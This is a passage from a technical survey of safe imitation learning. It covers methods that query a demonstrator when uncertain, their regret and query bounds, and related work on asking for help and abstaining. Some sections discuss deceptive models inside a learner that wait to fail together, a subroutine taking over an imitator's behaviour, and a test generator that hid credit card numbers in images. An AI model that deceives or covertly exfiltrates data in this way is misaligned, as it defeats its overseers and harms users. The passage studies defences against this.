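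Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, asked whether deceptive models might all predict correctly until the true policy had dropped out of the top set, and then fail together. Theorem 2 limits this risk, since correct predictions by other models don't lower the true policy's weight on average. With a small enough α, the true policy is very unlikely ever to drop out of the top set.

Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that needs fewer queries when there are two actions and the models are deterministic. It assumes that the true policy has a prior weight of at least δ, that deceptive models have a combined weight of at most ε, and that predictions based only on the other models are safe. For each action, the learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving models that predict it. It takes the action with the larger total if the difference exceeds ε, because deceptive models can't account for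 such a lead. It also acts if all surviving models agree, and otherwise asks the demonstrator.

As long as the total surviving weight is well above ε, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the learner asks, so each answer removes about half of the weight, and the total falls to around ε after about log(1/ε) queries. After that, each query removes at least one model of weight δ or more, so the learner needs about ε/δ more queries. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 7 queries in the first stage and 10,000 in the second.

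Christiano agreed that this settles the question for deterministic demonstrators, and expected a count of about ε²/δ² for randomised ones. But the ratio ε/δ plays the role of r, and Christiano still saw a significant chance that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Nobody in the debate had a way to measure it. In an undated paper, Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They reject several accounts of how a subroutine inside such a learner could take over its behaviour.

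### Approximating the top set

Running every program on the list is infeasible, so a practical version would need a manageable set of models that represents the plausible ones. Hubinger doubted that ordinary neural network training could supply this set, since it produces only one network, with no others to compare it with. Training several networks may not help much if they all make the same mistakes. Vlad Mikulik raised a similar concern. Cohen agreed that an ensemble's errors may be correlated and claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

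*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the method to train language models. Developers often take a model that imitates human text and train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, while limiting its KL divergence from the original model. This limit works poorly if the original is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which takes a weighted average of its models' predictions. If a model with 1 per cent of the weight predicts an action that the demonstrator would never take, the average gives that action a probability of about 1 per cent. A policy that always takes the action then has a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln 100, or about 4.6.

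In the experiment, a language model played a teacher and was rewarded for positive replies from a simulated student. With a limit of 20 for the whole conversation, it learned to say nothing, because the student then stayed silent too and silence counted as neutral. The limit did not prevent this behavior, even though few real teachers would act this way.

An underestimating imitator gives the forbidden action zero probability as long as the true policy is in the top set, so no finite limit on KL divergence permits that action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that any policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. They did not test the idea, because nobody knew how to approximate the imitator with reasonable computing power. They say an ensemble might be a first step, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes are possible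 unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use a related rule that is practical for a few given models. Their algorithm picks one of k models at random, samples an output from it and finds the probability each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it abstains.

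With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm produces each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it. For the two models of the sales representative, it would email with probability 0.5, phone with 0.1, go to the manager with 0.1 and abstain with 0.3, like the learner of Cohen and colleagues. It does this without listing all possible outputs, which would be impossible for long texts. A second attempt would reduce the probability of abstaining to 0.09.

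The algorithm guarantees that the probability of any kind of unsafe output is at most R times the average probability among the s safest models. Nobody has to know which models these are, and none of them has to match a demonstrator exactly. In a test with three image generators, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures, the algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number across 30 prompts. It abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts with one attempt and on none with four.

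The algorithm abstains often when safe models rarely give high probability to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that this overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of a text, even between harmless language models. An imitator that treated each long text as a single action would then query the demonstrator almost every time.

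## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Cohen and colleagues' learner has to compare every plausible model of the demonstrator, and nobody knows how to do this with a rich set of models. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Benjamin Plaut, Juan Liévano-Karim, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell, uses a simpler rule. Its learner asks for help when its current state is too far from any state in which the demonstrator has already given a suitable answer.

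The main theorem covers a single run without restarts, in which some actions may be irreversible and states may never repeat. As the run gets longer, the share of steps on which the agent queries tends to zero, and so does its regret per step, measured against a separate run of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues do not bound this regret, because the divergence they do bound can keep growing as the run continues.

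The theorem assumes a known policy class, realizability and a deterministic demonstrator. It also needs two assumptions about the environment.

### Local generalization and smoothness

*Local generalization* means that an answer from one state is nearly right in a similar state. Write each state as a list of n numbers, and let P(s, a) be the distribution of the next state after action a in state s. For any two states s and s′, the assumption is

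‖P(s, π⋆(s)) − P(s, π⋆(s′))‖ ≤ L·‖s − s′‖.

The left side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of next states. The right side is a constant L times the straight-line distance between s and s′. If L is 1 and the learner reuses an answer from a state 0.001 away, the probability of any outcome at the next step changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

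The four researchers give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. They argue that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, the two cases would not really be similar, and a better encoding would place them further apart.

This assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose the demonstrator on the bicycle twists the handlebar left below a lean of two degrees and right above it. Because leans of 1.99 and 2.01 degrees are almost identical, the assumption requires that twisting left or right at 1.99 degrees lead to almost the same next state, which isn't true of a bicycle. If the sensor measures to a thousandth of a degree, some finite L still satisfies the formula, but it may be as large as 1,000, and the regret bound is proportional to L.

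Plaut and colleagues needed a much weaker assumption for avoiding catastrophe, which is that the two actions are about equally safe near the point where the demonstrator switches between them. That is plausible for a lean of two degrees, since one wrong twist will rarely cause a fall.

The other assumption, *σ-smoothness*, prevents the environment from choosing the next state too precisely. Let β be a fixed baseline distribution, such as the uniform one, and let σ be a number between 0 and 1. A distribution p is σ-smooth if

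p(X) ≤ β(X)/σ for every set of states X.

With σ = 0.1, no range of leans can be more than ten times as probable as it is under the baseline β. With σ = 1, every state is an independent draw from β. The gauge that rises through 1,000 levels one at a time has a certain next level, so σ can be at most 1/1,000 with a uniform baseline. This condition is much weaker than independence because the distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far.

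### The algorithm

The method starts from a *default learner*, which predicts the demonstrator's actions well but takes no account of danger. At each step:

1. The default learner proposes an action for the current state.
2. If the demonstrator has chosen this same action in a stored state within distance ε, the learner takes it.
3. Otherwise, the learner asks, takes the action in the answer, and stores the state and its label.
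4. Whether or not the state is familiar, the learner also makes a random check with probability k/T. It asks for the label and uses the answer to train the default learner.

Suppose the learner has stored "left" at a lean of 1.5 degrees and "right" at 3.0, and ε is 0.3. At 2.9 degrees, if the default learner proposes "right", the learner twists right without asking. If the default learner proposes "left", the learner asks, because the nearest "left" is 1.4 degrees away. At 2.2 degrees, it asks in either case. CRSAIL's distance rule instead counts nearby labels regardless of their action.

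An unaided mistake therefore requires two things: the default learner must be wrong, and the demonstrator must have chosen that same wrong action in a very similar state. (In a familiar state, the learner takes the proposed action even when a random check contradicts it. The proof would also work if it obeyed the answer, and a practical version presumably would.)

### Three reductions

The proof starts with a default learner that sees the demonstrator's action after every step, then adapts that learner in three stages to earn reward without restarts.

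Finite VC dimension provides the default learner. An infinite policy class is too large to search directly, but if its VC dimension is d, a list of at most (41T)^d policies approximates it. For every policy in the class, some policy on the list differs from it on at most 1/T of the states, as measured by β. Under σ-smoothness, these two policies disagree about 1/σ times at most over the whole run. The default learner gives each policy on the list a weight and proposes each action with a probability equal to the weight behind it. After every label, it divides the weights of the policies that were wrong by e, or about 2.7. Its expected number of mistakes is then at most about

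1.6·(d·ln(41T) + 1/σ).

For a million steps, with d = 1 and σ = 0.1, this is 44.

The first reduction removes most of the labels by training the default learner only on the k random checks. The learner picks these steps at random, so they are representative of the run, and the total number of mistakes is at most T/k times the number on the checked steps.

The second reduction adds the familiarity test. By local generalization, a mistake that passes the test changes the probability of a catastrophe by at most Lε. If M is the expected number of mistakes, the total added risk is at most LεM.

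The test also adds queries, but only a limited number. If the default learner's proposal was wrong, the query counts among the M mistakes. If the proposal was right, the state must be more than ε away from every stored state with the same label. Only about 1/ε^n states this far apart fit into a region of fixed size.

The third reduction bounds action-based regret (from worse actions) and state-based regret (from worse states) separately, without changing the algorithm. The action-based regret is at most M because one step earns at most 1 point.

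For the state-based part, let Δ be the largest difference, at a given step, between the learner's and the demonstrator's probabilities of being in any set of states. Both start in the same state, so Δ begins at zero. It can grow only when the learner makes a mistake, and then by at most Lε. It therefore never exceeds LεM. The learner's states at any step are worth at most Δ less than the demonstrator's, and over T steps the loss is at most T·LεM. Altogether,

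regret ≤ M·(1 + LεT).

(The published proof treats "the next state is in this set" as the safe outcome and applies the second reduction. This works for every set at once, because the algorithm's behaviour doesn't depend on the rewards.)

In the classical bound for cloning, each expected mistake can lose all T points of a run. Here it loses at most 1 + LεT points. For a million steps with L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the maximum loss per expected mistake falls from a million points to 1,001.

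Each of the two impossibility constructions for learners without restarts breaks one of these limits. In the hidden interval construction, a single mistake does too much harm, while in the other, the learner makes too many small mistakes.

### The final theorem

With ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), the expected regret is at most of order

L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d·log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of queries is at most of order

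T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d + 1/σ + Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between any two states in the run, and the theorem takes the average of Dⁿ over runs. The exponent is below 1, so both quantities grow more slowly than T. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, d can stand for that instead, and the smoothness condition is unnecessary. The learner needs to know T in advance, but a standard trick of restarting the algorithm with ever larger values of T removes this requirement.

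The table gives ε and T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for a run of a million steps, ignoring all other factors. The last column gives the run length at which this formula gives one query per hundred steps.

| Dimensions, n | ε | Queries in a million steps | Steps until 1% are queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
| 3 | 0.03 | 178,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 9 (the bicycle) | 0.25 | 501,000 | 10⁴⁰ |
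| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The earlier algorithm of Plaut and colleagues had an exponent of (4n+1)/(4n+2), which gives 100,000 queries in one dimension and 720,000 in ten. It guaranteed only that the agent would avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues posed the question of reward in irreversible environments as an open problem, and the later paper answers it.

The factors left out of the table matter a lot. One example is a one-dimensional problem (d = 1) with leans rescaled to run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 and, generously, L = 1. On the 32,000 random checks, the default learner makes at most about 28 mistakes, so M is at most about 890. The regret bound is then about 890,000 points out of a million, which guarantees very little. Over a trillion steps, the same calculation limits the loss to at most 5 per cent, with queries at about 0.1 per cent of steps.

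More than 90% of the queries in the million-step example are random checks. The familiarity test adds only about 1,000 queries in new places, plus at most 890 where the proposal was wrong. When states are drawn independently, CAL's rule needs only about 29 labels for the same thresholds, so the new method wastes queries on easy problems. But it also covers narrow bands, and states whose distribution shifts during the run.

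### Can a learner tell that a state is unfamiliar?

The algorithm needs exact distances between states. The researchers compare this to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one is a major open problem. However, the learner needs only the distance to the nearest stored state with a given label, not the encoding itself.

Moderate errors in this distance would not invalidate the guarantee. If every measured distance is within a factor of two of the true distance, the same proof still works, with at most twice the harm per mistake and at most 2ⁿ times as many queries in unfamiliar states. A measure that treats two very different states as the same is more dangerous.

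Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found an example of this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and ran on to the right-hand wall. The agent could ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, what to do next, but it did not learn from the answers.

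The researchers tried five rules that used the agent's uncertainty about its action to decide when to ask for help. They also tried an anomaly detector, applied either to the screen image or to the agent's internal representation of it. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels. All the methods did better than no help, but none did better than asking equally often at random moments. The five uncertainty rules did clearly worse than random asking. With them, the agent rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin and mostly asked at the wall, after it had already missed the coin.

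Requests for help could have been better timed. Trinh and colleagues trained a rule on screen images from the test levels themselves. It asked at 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't, and did far better than random asking. A similar rule given only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. They conclude that the representation probably doesn't include the coin, because the agent could succeed during training by running right.

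The theorem's algorithm stores labels and measures distances to them. The experiment doesn't test this algorithm, but it shows how the distance measure could fail. If the learner's representation omits the coin, a level with a misplaced coin looks exactly like a familiar level, and no choice of ε will make the learner ask for help.

A better encoding could solve this by placing all "left" states at least some distance g from all "right" states. Local generalization would then always hold, with L = 1/g, and for ε below g the learner would make no mistakes in states that pass the familiarity test. But the encoding may have to contain much of what the learner is supposed to learn, since anyone who could compute those distances would already know when the demonstrator turns left.

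Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have widely studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs for image classifiers, but less so for systems that act. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley describes an open-source benchmark by Nguyen, Plaut, Trinh and Danesh for learning when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert.

### Dimensions and recordings

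Over a million steps in nine or ten dimensions, the learner asks for help at about half of them, so the theorem is of little use for most robots. Irreversibility may not be the cause. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, an earlier method by Ortner and Ryabko for infinite state spaces has a regret bound with the same exponent, even though it assumes that the learner can recover from every error.

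The familiarity test depends on the region the learner visits. Nine coordinates describe a bicycle's state, but they don't vary independently when it is ridden well, because the lean, the handlebar angle and their rates of change are closely linked. If the visited states lie near a surface of two or three dimensions, the number of states at least ε apart grows with that lower dimension. The designer could then choose a smaller ε and fewer random checks. This works only while the learner stays near the surface, and a bicycle that starts to fall will leave it.

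The learner also starts with no data, so its first step is always a query. The four researchers expect that recordings of the demonstrator could greatly reduce the number of queries, since the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by querying, but they do not prove a bound for this. Recordings seem better suited to this method than to plain cloning, because the learner will query the demonstrator if it drifts away from the recorded states. In one dimension, however, most queries are random checks, so the recordings would also have to train the default learner well enough that it needs fewer checks.

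Computation is another obstacle. At T = 1,000,000, the bound on the number of policies in the list is 41 million for VC dimension 1 and about 10⁷⁶ for VC dimension 10. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and they leave methods that avoid building the list explicitly to future work. The learner must also observe the complete state, which a driver can't do when a corner blocks the view.

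### Doing better than a safe demonstrator

Two earlier results bound regret in irreversible environments, but only for a finite number of states. On a long enough run, a learner can ask about every one of these states, so it doesn't need a measure of similarity between them.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes less about the demonstrator than imitation does. In every state, the demonstrator must avoid actions that permanently reduce what the learner can earn, and must choose the best long-term action with at least some small probability p. Its other choices may be poor. The learner then has low regret even relative to the best possible policy, so it can outperform the demonstrator.

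The learner imitates the demonstrator only in avoiding unsafe actions. It starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the demonstrator. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the demonstrator would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the action is safe, because the demonstrator never takes unsafe actions. If not, the learner *delegates*, letting the demonstrator act in its place, and updates its beliefs from what it sees. It drops hypotheses that become very improbable.

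Suppose a driver never crashes but takes the fastest road only one time in ten. An imitator would do the same. Kosoy's learner would find out that all the driver's roads are safe and then always take the fastest. If the driver never took that road, the learner could not tell whether it was safe, which is why p has to be above zero. Delegating at every step would not achieve low regret, because the learner would then get only the demonstrator's reward.

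Kosoy discounts future rewards, so the effective length of the run is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor per step. The bound on total regret grows with the ¾ power of this length, and the bound on the number of delegations grows with the ¼ power. For an effective length of a million steps, this gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations, before other factors. But both bounds also contain a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which raises the regret bound to about one million, as large as the effective length itself.

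The learner in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) gets a different kind of help. It specifies a policy and receives a *rollout*, a sample of what would happen if it followed that policy. This resembles calling a simulator more than querying a demonstrator, since it doesn't show what a demonstrator would do. For a large class of irreversible environments, the learner's regret grows with √T, and the number of rollout steps it requests grows only with log T. In grid-world experiments, the method outperformed two standard algorithms that assume errors are recoverable.

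The constants include a number that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case this number makes both the regret and the number of rollouts proportional to T. Their own bounds hold even if the irreversible action is as bad as possible, but they need local generalization.

Dividing each coordinate of a continuous task into bins gives a finite number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Ten bins for each of the bicycle's nine coordinates would give a billion states, and a learner with no measure of similarity between states could not apply the demonstrator's answer for one state to another.

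### When nobody is available to answer

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the demonstrator with the option of doing nothing. At each step, the learner receives an input x and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The learner knows that the policy is beneficial at a central, familiar input, and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If L is 1, the learner can lose at most 3 points by committing at distance 3 from the centre.

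Two theorems show that caution can be necessary but insufficient. In the first, if very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, a learner that always commits on the first step can have infinite expected regret. In the second, every input in a run of T steps is at distance T, and committing might earn 1 point each time or lose about LT points. The learner can find out which only by trying, so no algorithm can keep regret sublinear.

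Liaw and Plaut's method commits only inside a trusted region around the centre, and only where past rewards have not shown that committing is harmful. The region grows with the length of the run. The method's regret is sublinear when inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. Unlike an imitator, this learner sees its rewards and learns from bad but bearable experiences, much as someone becomes more careful with food after food poisoning. The regret bound depends exponentially on the number of dimensions, and Liaw and Plaut consider it most meaningful when there are few.
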